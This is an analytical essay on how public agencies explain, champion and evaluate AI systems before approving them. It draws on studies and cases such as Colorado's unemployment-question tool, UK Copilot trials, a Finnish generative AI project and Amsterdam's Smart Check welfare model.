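An agency can easily confuse explaining how a model produced a score with explaining why the agency uses the model. Suppose a council will approve a fraud model only if it is explainable. The developers add a chart to each case that shows which inputs raised the score, and report that they have met the condition. But the councillors had wanted to know why the agency was scoring benefit claimants at all. Both sides believe the condition has been met, although no one has answered the councillors' question.

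The experts' interpretations of "contestability" varied even more. Their groups of cards had titles such as "control", "appeals procedure", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". An appeals procedure helps one person who disputes a decision, while an audit can expose a fault that affects thousands of people, so an official who needs one cannot use the other in its place. One expert spoke of "redress" instead of "contestability". Another said that, in their experience, the different disciplines do not talk to each other.

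These were specialists working in a European context, many of whom Schmude and colleagues found through their own networks. The study does not show how often such confusion affects an approval. But if AI policy specialists disagree about these words, a councillor and a data scientist probably will too.

Local officials may lack a shared vocabulary even for basic terms such as "algorithm". For *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Jonk and Iren (2021) interviewed 12 officials from seven Dutch municipalities and an organisation that provides services to several others. Only one municipality said it explicitly used data science. Most of the others described what they did as business intelligence, a term for reports and dashboards based on an organisation's data, even though it relied on algorithms. Some officials regarded an algorithm as just another tool, and some municipalities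 did not know that software they had bought contained one. If a director asks staff for a list of the agency's algorithms, they could therefore answer honestly and still leave most of them out.

The interviews also suggest why such misunderstandings last. Staff informed senior managers and councils about data projects, but the initiative nearly always came from the staff. Senior managers became closely involved mainly when a problem threatened to attract public or political attention. By then, they had missed the stage when asking what a word meant would have been most useful.

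The way officials describe an AI system's goal can affect whether the system seems to succeed. One municipality announced that its fraud algorithm would detect more fraud. The algorithm found about as many cases as before, but staff spent 95% less time on the work, and 95% of the clients no longer had to send in forms and bank statements. The system fell short of its stated goal, but officials later decided that they had described the goal badly.

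A council that approves a system for "better fraud detection" might expect more cases, less work or fewer false accusations, and these can require different designs. The stated goal can also fail to account for the people whom the system wrongly flags.

### What training can fix

Training can help officials who receive the information but cannot interpret it. Inspectors can learn that a flag is a reason to check, not a finding of fraud. Managers can learn what statisticians mean by "significant", and developers can learn how benefit rules work. An agreed list of terms would take little effort to produce, and officials told Jonk and Iren that they needed a common language.

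One manager whom Dankloff and colleagues interviewed had a technical background and still found some bias analyses too complex to follow. A short course will not help a councillor understand more than that manager did. For the hardest questions, an agency probably needs someone who can check the developers' work. Another manager in the study had hired an outside firm to audit an algorithm.

Other problems arise because someone is absent, and training does not fix those. A policymaker who understands precision and recall cannot influence how a model is judged if two developers decide that without her. Citizens cannot object to a design they have never heard about. A director who understands ranges and sample sizes cannot use them if the people who handled the report before her took them out. She would learn more if the person who ran the test attended the meeting where she decides whether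 to deploy the system.

Being present is not always enough either. One adviser in the Dutch interviews took part as an "involved bystander" and found it hard to see what technical choices would mean in real life. That adviser needed training as well as involvement. The police intelligence officers understood the fault in the burglary times and told the right people, who dismissed it. They needed someone with authority over both groups to hear the disagreement and settle it, rather than more training.

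None of these researchers tested a remedy. Jonk and Iren recommend teaching managers about algorithms and involving senior managers and policymakers more actively. If an agency can do only one at first, more active involvement seems the better choice, because a policymaker who cannot follow the statistics can still tell the developers how the agency plans to use the results. The team working on the poverty model never managed to find this out.

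## Persuasion and disagreement inside the agency

Information can get lost on its way up an agency even when nobody intends it. But the people who explain an AI system often want officials to approve it, and this affects what they say. An explanation becomes advocacy when its aim changes from helping an official decide to getting her to agree, though everything the speaker says may still be true. The change is easiest to see when the official objects, because an advocate tends to assume she has not understood and explains the system again instead of reconsidering it.

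Kawakami and colleagues identified 19 US public agencies that had used, dropped or considered AI in human services, and interviewed 16 people from the three that took part. The participants were six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two leaders of frontline teams and two frontline workers. In 90-minute sessions, they discussed their work and their past decisions about AI, then used a shared online board to suggest what should guide such decisions in future. The frontline participants skipped the questions about past decisions.

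Most participants wanted their agency to use more AI. Contacts at the agencies chose whom the researchers met, so people with serious doubts may be missing from the sample.

### The director who said no

Several leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that getting "buy-in" from other leaders was one of their biggest challenges. The developers of a child-maltreatment risk tool faced this obstacle when one director kept it out of use. They had meant the tool to help staff decide which reports to pursue.

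The only account of the director's reasons comes from the developers' manager. The director belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, and child services had once investigated her family. She wondered how the tool would have scored her family and assumed it would not have helped. The manager thought she had misunderstood the tool and that it "probably would have really benefited her" because her case would have been extremely low-risk.

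The manager may be right. If the director believed that the model gives every young minority parent a high score, the developers could have checked by entering such a family's details. The word "probably" suggests that they had not. A low score for one family would not have settled the matter. The director might have wanted to know how often the model wrongly gave high scores to families like hers, or she might have thought that the agency should not score families at all.

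The manager also tried to avoid the agency's attorneys, complaining that they "only consider the risks and not the benefits". A developer who avoids the lawyers and attributes the director's opposition to a misunderstanding will mostly hear from people who already agree, even though lawyers can be too cautious.

Some objections come from people who are familiar with the technology. One research and development employee, who had watched colleagues build several AI tools, was wary of using algorithms to make decisions about people with little power. The employee argued that agencies choose outcomes that interest them rather than the people they serve, and said colleagues were tired of hearing this argument.

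### What worried frontline workers

Leaders and developers believed that frontline workers were especially likely to oppose AI, and they described efforts to "convince" them. They explained this opposition differently than the frontline participants did.

| Subject | What leaders and developers thought | What frontline participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Staff fear that AI will replace them | The tool adds work that people higher up do not see |
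| Knowledge | Staff do not understand machine learning and get their ideas from popular media | Leaders do not understand frontline work, and offices record data inconsistently |
| Control | Staff wrongly think the tool will make decisions for them | Staff have too little say in what the model predicts and when they may depart from it |

One frontline worker who had helped pilot a tool was frustrated by the claim that staff only had to "push a button". She compared the way small tasks accumulated to "death by a 1,000 cuts". The tool would be only as good as its data, and someone would have to make sure that offices recorded the same things in the same way.

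A researcher at one agency warned that a new tool would create extra work for frontline workers. Someone suggested software that would fill in the data automatically, but the developers could not provide it because they did not control the system in which staff entered the data.

Another frontline participant worried that an attorney might use a reassuring score in court to argue that children should return home, even though the agency's staff knew about violence or drug use there. Some developers tried to prevent such misuse by adding a note on what the score does and does not mean, but participants acknowledged that they had little control over what happened in court.

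Pilots did not reliably reveal these concerns. One frontline worker said colleagues were running a new tool without really evaluating it. They may have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. If a pilot produces few complaints, an agency leader could easily mistake this for approval.

If leaders misidentify a concern, they are likely to respond badly. One developer said workers kept fearing replacement no matter how often the team explained that the tool was meant to inform decisions. Some of them may actually have been worried about data entry, and promising that their jobs were safe would not have addressed that worry.

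This evidence is thin because the researchers spoke to only four frontline participants. Leaders elsewhere have good reason to think staff worry about their jobs. *Fault Lines* lists a great fear that AI will replace workers among the social challenges of using it in British local government, though that fear does not necessarily come from ignorance.

For *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week pilot of Microsoft's Copilot. Among the 103 whose general attitude to the tool stayed the same or improved, the share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%, while the share worried about jobs or skills rose from 20% to 43%. Among the 21 whose attitude worsened, the share worried about jobs or skills rose from 5%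 to 48%.

Employees in the pilot received training, used the tool for weeks and became more worried about their jobs or skills. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such worries fade once people learn how the technology works. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and the category of jobs and skills included concerns such as relying too much on AI.

Frontline workers don't seem to avoid AI in general. In a survey covering four regions of the world, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 71% of frontline workers used generative AI, compared with 64% of other public employees. The researchers had previously argued that part of its appeal is that workers can adapt it to their own needs. A caseworker could therefore choose to use a chatbot and, without contradicting herself, object to a risk score that she had no part in designing.

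People who know little about AI may be more enthusiastic about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, found this among consumers, using data from several countries and six further studies. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it could do. The researchers suggest that companies might benefit from maintaining this aura of magic.

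Agency leaders may not react the way consumers do. If they do, a clear explanation could reduce support for a system, so a developer who mainly wants approval would have a reason to explain less.

### Road scores that the vendor would not explain

People who object to an AI tool sometimes cannot find out whether they are right. One of the agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied had bought an AI tool that rated the condition of roads. A city council member noticed that the scores favoured investment in some of the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked the vendor for an explanation, the vendor replied that the information was proprietary.

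The reason could have been innocent, such as worse road damage in those neighbourhoods, or the tool could have missed damage elsewhere. Without an explanation, the council member could not show that the scores were biased, and the vendor did not have to justify them. The city could still have sent its own engineers to inspect some roads in rich and poor areas, which would have shown whether the scores were wrong, though perhaps not why.

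The official who told this story had learned from it to word contracts more carefully, but doubted that this would achieve much, because a vendor can sell to someone else if a city demands too much. Companies had told the official that it was "not profitable to be ethical". British officials have similar complaints. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes to a product.

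Participants in the American study suggested making vendors at least partly liable for lawsuits over their tools, and letting agencies share ratings of vendors. Liability might have made this vendor more willing to look into the road scores, but it could also lead vendors to disclose even less.

### A generative AI tool that was hard to stop

Advocacy can continue long after the first approval. In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) followed the development of a generative AI tool in a Finnish public organisation for nearly 18 months. The tool used a large language model to help benefit claims specialists navigate scattered and constantly changing guidance. It never became accurate, precise or consistent enough to work as promised, but the team kept developing it.

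The researchers identified nine recurring justifications. Five were about the tool: efficiency, cost savings, staff well-being, fairness to citizens and desirability, where the team often treated people's wish for the tool as a sign of its value. The other four were about the process and the ideology behind it: that speed, bold initiative and experimentation are virtues, and that setbacks are a normal part of innovation.

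Three of the nine were especially persuasive together: that the tool would make work faster and decisions more consistent, that it would reduce the mental load on claims specialists, and that it would treat citizens more fairly. In *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (2026), Choroszewicz and Rannisto attribute this partly to the values of the Nordic welfare state, where people expect public bodies to be efficient, protect workers and treat citizens equally.

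The combination probably also made the project easier to defend in a meeting, since a manager who doubted the savings could still support it for the sake of the staff. But all three benefits depended on the tool giving correct answers. A claims specialist who has to check every answer may save no time and have more to think about. If she misses a mistake, the citizen may receive the wrong benefit.

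When the tool performed poorly, the team increasingly blamed its users and the organisation. The team said that staff needed more training or better prompts, that the documents were in the wrong format, or that the organisation lacked "AI readiness". Some of this may have been true, since a language model can easily misread a badly organised document. But the claims specialists were well placed to judge whether an answer was right, and the team now saw their behaviour as part of the problem. Meanwhile, the team had formed alliances with managers and consultants, who had more influence over the project's future.

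The tool's opacity made it hard to settle what was wrong. Suppose a claims specialist asks whether someone can keep a benefit during two months abroad, and the tool gives the wrong answer. It may have found an outdated document or misread the right one, or the question may have been unclear. If nobody can tell which, the team can try new documents, then new instructions for the model, then training for the staff. Each attempt is reasonable, and the team can't conclude from any single failure that the next attempt will fail too.

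The team could also hope for a better language model. Choroszewicz and Rannisto report that people expected improvements to come from outside, and that they were wrong several times.

But opacity only partly explains why the project was so hard to stop. An agency can decide that a tool gives too many wrong answers without knowing why it gives them. The team could have collected 200 real questions, asked experienced claims specialists to judge the answers, and agreed in advance to pause if fewer than 95% were correct. The right threshold is debatable, but agreeing on one would have made it clear to everyone what counted as failure.

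University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* (2026) quotes Choroszewicz as saying that such projects often continue because persuasive justifications make them hard to stop. The study covers one organisation, so it can show how this happens but not how often. The tool was also an early one. The researchers presented findings from a year of fieldwork in July 2024, in *Boundary work and justification practices around GenAI in the Finnish public sector*, and language models have improved greatly since then. A similar tool might work well today, but someone who expects better models next year could also pause the project and test it again when they arrive.

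### Who has the knowledge and who has the power

The Finnish team had more control over the tool than the claims specialists did, which seems to be common. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on how public organisations try to use AI responsibly, to find out why the same measure, such as an audit or a training course, works in one organisation and fails in another. They started with 1,301 documents and kept 21 studies based on real cases, nine of them from Scandinavia.

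One main finding was a tension between power and expertise. Technical teams often had authority over the measures meant to keep their own systems in check. In several cases, developers decided what an audit or impact assessment would cover, which sidelined people who knew the field. One organisation moved an AI model from finance to healthcare without adapting it. When organisations invited more people to take part, those confident about technology sometimes dominated the discussion.

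As in the Dutch interviews, technical staff sometimes gained this power by default because roles were unclear and few others understood the system. Gagua and colleagues call the result "code-level bureaucracy", meaning that developers writing code make decisions that officials or caseworkers used to make case by case.

Organisations did better where technical and other staff shared their expertise, had clear roles and made sure their advice led to changes. An employment service made its system fairer by having experts validate it every quarter. In a Danish child-protection project, involving people inside the organisation helped shift priorities from saving money to protecting children.

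Training sometimes helped staff interpret a system's output, but in other cases it led them to rely on the system more and oversee it less. If an agency offers training mainly to overcome objections, workers may stop objecting without getting better at spotting mistakes.

Many of the studies did not clearly explain why a measure had succeeded or failed, so Gagua and colleagues often had to infer the reason. The 21 studies include the Dutch interviews by Dankloff and colleagues and a paper by Veale and two co-authors, so the review does not independently confirm the findings of either.

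The imbalance can also go the other way. The director who blocked the child-welfare tool had the power to stop a system that its developers understood better than she did. If the manager was right that she had made a mistake, the agency lost a useful tool because nobody checked an assumption.

### Telling a mistake from a refusal

Advocates are sometimes right that people have the facts wrong. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study covering several fields, found that decisions about adopting AI depend partly on people's beliefs about what it can do, which are not always accurate. Mistaken beliefs can favour a system or count against it, so an agency should check the facts behind enthusiasm as carefully as those behind an objection.

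If people in the agency object to the benefits model from the earlier example, it helps to separate what the agency can check from what someone has to decide.

| Objection | What the agency can check | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "It uses people's nationality." | The model's inputs, and whether any of them closely reflects nationality | Whether to accept an input that does |
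| "It will give my team more work." | The hours that staff spend on it in a pilot | Whether the benefits justify those hours |
| "It is unfair to group A." | The false positive rate, which is more than twice as high for group A | Whether that difference is acceptable and lawful |
| "We should not score people who ask for help." | Whether the objector has an accurate picture of how the agency uses the scores | Whether to have the system at all |

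Developers can find out what kind of objection someone has by asking, "If we showed you that this was not true, would you support the system?" Someone who worries only that the system uses nationality might say yes, and the developers can then show her the inputs. If she says no, she has another reason, and they should ask what it is.

People may start with a factual objection because they expect officials to take it more seriously than a moral one, so a moral objection they raise later is not necessarily an excuse.

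Advocates should answer the equivalent question, "What result would make you stop?" If a developer cannot name one, an agency leader learns that the developer's support does not depend on the evidence. Someone other than the developer should probably put these questions to frontline workers, who may be reluctant to criticise a system in front of the person who built it. Kawakami and colleagues also helped create the Situate AI Guidebook, a toolkit for discussing such matters early.

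People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, interviewed 18 people from community organisations, universities and the public sector about a tool that predicts crime in Chicago. Different groups used the tool's bias as evidence for different criminal justice reforms, depending on their values and political aims. The city could not decide which of those reforms to choose just by measuring the bias more precisely.

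An agency can also misrepresent an objection to a system's purpose by treating it as a technical question. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about AI systems, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in three US jurisdictions. Other researchers had recorded that affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection as a question about the tool's design. The county's ethical review focused instead on how well the tool predicted risk, and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

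That reasoning assumes that the agency should predict the risk at all. A family that disagrees could accept every accuracy figure in the review and still object. The documents cannot show what officials said to each other in private, but an agency leader who relied on the documents would not have learned that some families opposed predicting the risk.

In September 2020, before the Detroit city council voted on its facial recognition contract, the activist Tawana Petty told members that the technology was racially biased, and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every possible tool.

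Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated Petty's criticism as merely a preference that other concerns could outweigh. Tate may have given more weight to the victims, which is a legitimate choice for an elected official even if Petty thought it was wrong. But the council could have checked Petty's claim about racial bias, and Tate's answer did not address it.

Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly document demands not to deploy a system. The record could include the demand in the objector's own words, the name of the official who rejected it, and the reason. The official could still approve the system, but could not call the objection a misunderstanding without saying what the objector had misunderstood.

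## Test results shown to decision-makers

A test result can settle some objections to a system and is often the most persuasive thing a developer can show an agency leader. But the result depends on what the developer measured and on the baseline the system was compared with. A system that looks worth buying against one baseline can look useless against another, as a Colorado trial published in March 2026 shows.

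### A tool for unemployment claims

When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, a frontline worker called an adjudicator decides whether they are eligible. If the claimant and the former employer disagree about why the job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of questions, which they copy and edit for each claim.

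In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts these questions. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to ask about. The adjudicator picks topics or types instructions, and a second model writes questions for the adjudicator to edit. The researchers developed the tool with the state's labor department and the US Department of Labor.

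Claims contain sensitive personal information, so the researchers did all the work in a secure test environment that the state controlled. They had to use a small open model that could run there, and such models have improved greatly since.

Eight adjudicators wrote questions for about ten past claims a week. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the starting condition was random. The 200 claims came from people who had quit their jobs. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts in total. No claimant received any of the questions.

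Six reviewers from the labor department then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, each time choosing the one that would be better to send. They did not know which drafts were written by adjudicators with the tool, by adjudicators without it or by the model alone, and which were the questions that staff had originally sent.

| What the researchers looked at | Result | What an official might conclude |
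|---|---|---|
| The model alone against the original questions | Reviewers preferred the model 54% of the time and the original 31% | Go |
| Adjudicators' opinions | All eight found the tool useful | Go |
| Quality with and without the tool | No clear difference in 750 comparisons | No-go |
| Drafting time with and without the tool | 4 seconds less with the tool, which could easily be chance | No-go |

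The top result is weaker than it looks. It comes from only 90 comparisons, and reviewers with no real preference would produce a result that strong by chance about one time in ten. Magesh and colleagues nevertheless write that the model "significantly outperformed" the original questions, a phrase usually used for results that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

### Why the comparison with past cases misleads

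Different people wrote the original questions and the trial questions, and they worked in different conditions. The original writers had a backlog of claims to get through. The adjudicators in the trial had no such pressure, saw the relevant details on one screen and knew that researchers were studying their work. Managers had helped choose them, so they may also have been better than average. Any of these differences could improve the questions even if the tool contributed nothing, but a director who hears that the tool writes better questions than her staff did in the past will probably expect the staff to improve once they have it.

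The researchers could check this because the same adjudicators also worked without the tool. Reviewers preferred these unaided drafts to the original questions 56% of the time and preferred the original questions 26% of the time, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. So people in the trial did better than past staff without AI, and the tool brought no measurable further gain. If the researchers had tested adjudicators only with the tool and compared their drafts with the original questions, they would probably have credited the tool with an improvement that came from the people and the conditions.

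A backlog does not affect how a model writes, so the comparison between the model alone and the original questions still suggests, more narrowly, that the model can write better questions than the department was sending. But the plan was for adjudicators to edit the drafts, and reviewers preferred the adjudicators' questions to the model's, whether or not the adjudicators had used the tool. Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time. On complicated claims, editing used up the time the draft had saved.

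The unaided baseline also has a weakness, because it was measured under conditions that Magesh and colleagues argue were close to ideal. They argue that the tool would probably improve quality when claims surge and the department must hire inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Adjudicators under pressure might also edit less, and their edits were what improved the drafts.

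The department may have a cheaper way to improve the questions. If the unaided adjudicators did well because they had more time or could see the whole claim on one screen, it could hire more people or redesign its software. The trial does not show which of these mattered, but a director who saw only the comparison with past cases would have no reason to consider either option.

The reviewers judged only the questions. The researchers did not measure whether better questions led to fewer rounds of correspondence, faster payments or fewer wrong decisions on claims.

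### Liking a tool and working better with it

Six of the eight adjudicators said they would use the tool regularly, and the other two said sometimes. Only half thought it saved them time. Their satisfaction may have some value, since staff are easier to keep when the job is less tedious, but an agency should count it as a separate benefit, not as evidence of better work.

The tool may have helped some adjudicators more than others. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Their drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but just as good with it. This matters because a claimant's chances should not depend on who handles the claim. However, the finding rests on two people, whom the researchers singled out because of what they said about the tool after using it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that less experienced staff benefit most,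 but they did not group the adjudicators by experience.

Other organisations simplified the results when they repeated them. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions". The project also won a national award in 2026. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* explains that the project stood out for its commitment to evaluation, but an official in another state who hears about an award-winning tool could easily assume that it had performed well.

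### How much time Copilot saves

In 2024 the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises text in programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service gave licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies for three months, and 7,115 people answered a survey near the end. The agency reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

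The respondents estimated their own savings by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts used the middle of each range and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes. The analysts had no comparison group and could not tell how people spent the time they saved. The respondents were probably keener than most licence holders, because only 2% had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. A finance director who multiplied 26 minutes by the number of licences would therefore probably overestimate the savings.

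One of the 12 bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, examined the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without it. Of the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot.

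The department then corrected the savings for two things that a simple survey misses. Analysts counted the time spent as a loss when people had not used what Copilot produced, or had done a task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved per task, before correction | Hours saved per task, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
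| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction may be too harsh, since some of the extra tasks could have been worth doing. But it shows how much of a reported saving can depend on a choice that a briefing might not mention.

The corrected figures still rely on people's guesses, so researchers also watched 11 employees do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although people had recorded savings on data analysis in their diaries.

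Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain any of these results. The slides still show why a figure for time saved means little without one for quality. The department concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, even though it had reported that the results for two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries.

Opponents of Copilot could misuse this evaluation as easily as its supporters could. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, but productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. The finding therefore does not show that Copilot failed to improve productivity.

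The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, added a large comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 employees without a licence about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. Users reported spending 10 minutes less a day on these tasks, and the gap rose to 19 minutes after analysts adjusted for differences between the groups. Nearly all of the increase came from adjusting for interest in AI. DWP suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of the benefit. But it measured interest after people had used Copilot, and acknowledges that using the tool may have affected their answers.

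The 19 minutes also appears to be an average per task, not a daily total. Savings on the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information. They average 19 minutes and add up to 155, but a daily saving of 155 minutes is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour a day. An official who compared DWP's 19 minutes with the Government Digital Service's 26 would be comparing the saving on one task with the saving over a whole day.

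### What to put in a briefing

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly and to document how staff work before the AI system arrives, because this is hard to reconstruct later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) collected no data before its trial and had to rely partly on what people remembered.

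A briefing on a trial can be honest and short. Below is a possible briefing on Colorado's tool. Its last sentence is invented to show what a stopping rule would add.

> "Eight adjudicators, whom managers helped choose, wrote questions for 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Reviewers who did not know which drafts were written with the tool saw no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved about four seconds a draft. Drafts written with the tool looked better than those from past cases, but so did drafts the same staff wrote without it. We have not tested the tool with new staff, during a backlog or on the final decisions. It did not meet the minimum we agreed beforehand for going ahead, which was to improve quality or save at least a minute a draft."

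A summary of a trial should tell an agency leader who took part, what the researchers measured, what they compared it with, and the range of savings that the data allow. If the estimated saving is four seconds, for example, a margin of error of five seconds would mean that the tool saves almost no time, while a margin of a minute would mean that the trial was too small to tell.

### Deciding in advance what would mean no

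After a trial, a team can nearly always find a good result to report. Suppose developers run 11 independent tests of a useless tool and count as a success any result that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. DWP guarded against this by choosing its 11 tests before it collected any data and applying a stricter standard to each. This prevents analysts from picking the most flattering result, but an agency also needs to decide which results would lead it to stop.

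Nevada's employment agency hired Google to build a tool that drafts rulings when people appeal decisions about unemployment benefits. The contract required the tool to produce rulings that state workers judged correct at least 90% of the time, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. These problems delayed the launch, which the agency was still preparing in March 2026.

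The threshold gave the agency a clear reason to wait, but a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the result is. If a tool gets 45 out of 50 appeals right, it scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With 450 out of 500, the range narrows to between 87% and 92%. The agency should therefore set the number of test cases in advance and decide whether the whole range must be above the threshold.

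A pass threshold should also come with a limit on the number of attempts. A tool that is right only 85% of the time would pass a test requiring at least 45 correct out of 50 about one time in five. Given three separate tests on new cases, it would pass at least one slightly more than half the time. Developers should be able to fix faults and try again, but without a deadline or a limit on attempts, a weak system can be retested until it passes.

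Nevada's threshold also has no human baseline. A tool that scores 90% would make things worse if reviewers would judge 97% of staff rulings correct, but it might be an improvement if that figure is 80%. The agency could compare the two by mixing old staff rulings with the tool's and asking reviewers to judge them all without knowing which were which.

Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. But a human check can add 10 to 30 minutes, so the simplest appeals might take longer than before. However, the agency has shown that it can reject AI projects. It dropped a separate one for invoicing because it was not delivering the promised benefits.

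### Gradual rollout

Magesh and colleagues think agencies should introduce tools like Colorado's in stages and keep evaluating them, instead of making a single yes-or-no decision. Their main reason is that a test environment cannot reproduce the pressure of real work. Adjudicators might also spend less time editing as they get used to the tool. An agency could start where the evidence is most promising, for example with new staff.

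A gradual rollout can double as an experiment. The British guidance suggests choosing at random who gets access first. Suppose Colorado hired 40 adjudicators and gave the tool to 20 of them immediately and to the other 20 three months later. Both groups would handle live claims under the same workload, so the department would avoid the main problems with its two earlier baselines. It could then compare how long each group took to handle claims and how often appeals overturned each group's decisions.

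The cost is that real claimants bear the tool's mistakes, so the department would need to watch for harm during the three months.

Stopping a rollout may also get harder at each stage. In the cross-government Copilot trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Business and Trade, some users found it hard to readjust when they lost their licences. Staff who like a tool will object to losing it, even if it has not improved their work. A staged rollout therefore needs a stopping threshold for each stage, which makes it a series of smaller go/no-go decisions.

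In *Test and Learn*, an official British guide to developing policy in small steps, Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues (2026) recommend increasing investment as confidence grows and evaluating the result rigorously before expanding. They consider the approach less useful for statutory systems and other work that leaves little room for changes along the way. Unemployment insurance is partly such a system, because although Colorado could change how its tool words a question from month to month, the law sets who is eligible for benefits.

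## Two systems stopped after officials were briefed

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a system called Smart Check on welfare applicants, then dropped it because the results were poor. Nine years earlier, New Zealand's minister for social development had stopped a study of a child-maltreatment model before the model scored any children, because she objected to the study itself. Records of both cases show in unusual detail who explained what to whom.

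### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or make a home visit. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, provided for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

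The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the applications they investigated. In an internal document, they projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

They knew such systems could go badly wrong. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was recent, and Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors. The team therefore chose a glass-box model, an explainable boosting machine, so that staff could see why an application scored highly. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

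The team still had to test for bias, because a readable model does not show whether its mistakes will fall evenly on different groups. For example, people in one group may have more addresses on file than people in another.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Sennay Ghebreab, whose lab at the University of Amsterdam was among those the city says it consulted, points out that such a model can pick up the investigators' biases. The records were also unrepresentative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

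### The Participation Council's objections

In the autumn of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and their representatives. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said they wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage.

After two more meetings the members remained opposed. The team cut the number of inputs and removed age in response to their comments, but in March 2022 the council wrote in a letter that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

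The city also defended Smart Check as proportionate. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, listed "proportionality" among the system's advantages because a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. The city was comparing the model with its own caseworkers, while the council weighed the scoring of every applicant against the small number of frauds.

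The city's argument has some merit, because caseworkers already check every application. The 3% figure counts against the model only if scoring people is more intrusive than the existing check or produces more false alarms. But promising fewer investigations did not address the objection about rights.

Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" and that members were afraid of another scandal. He may have been right that they would not change their minds, but they sent their letter two months before the team had any results from its first bias test, so the city had little evidence to offer them.

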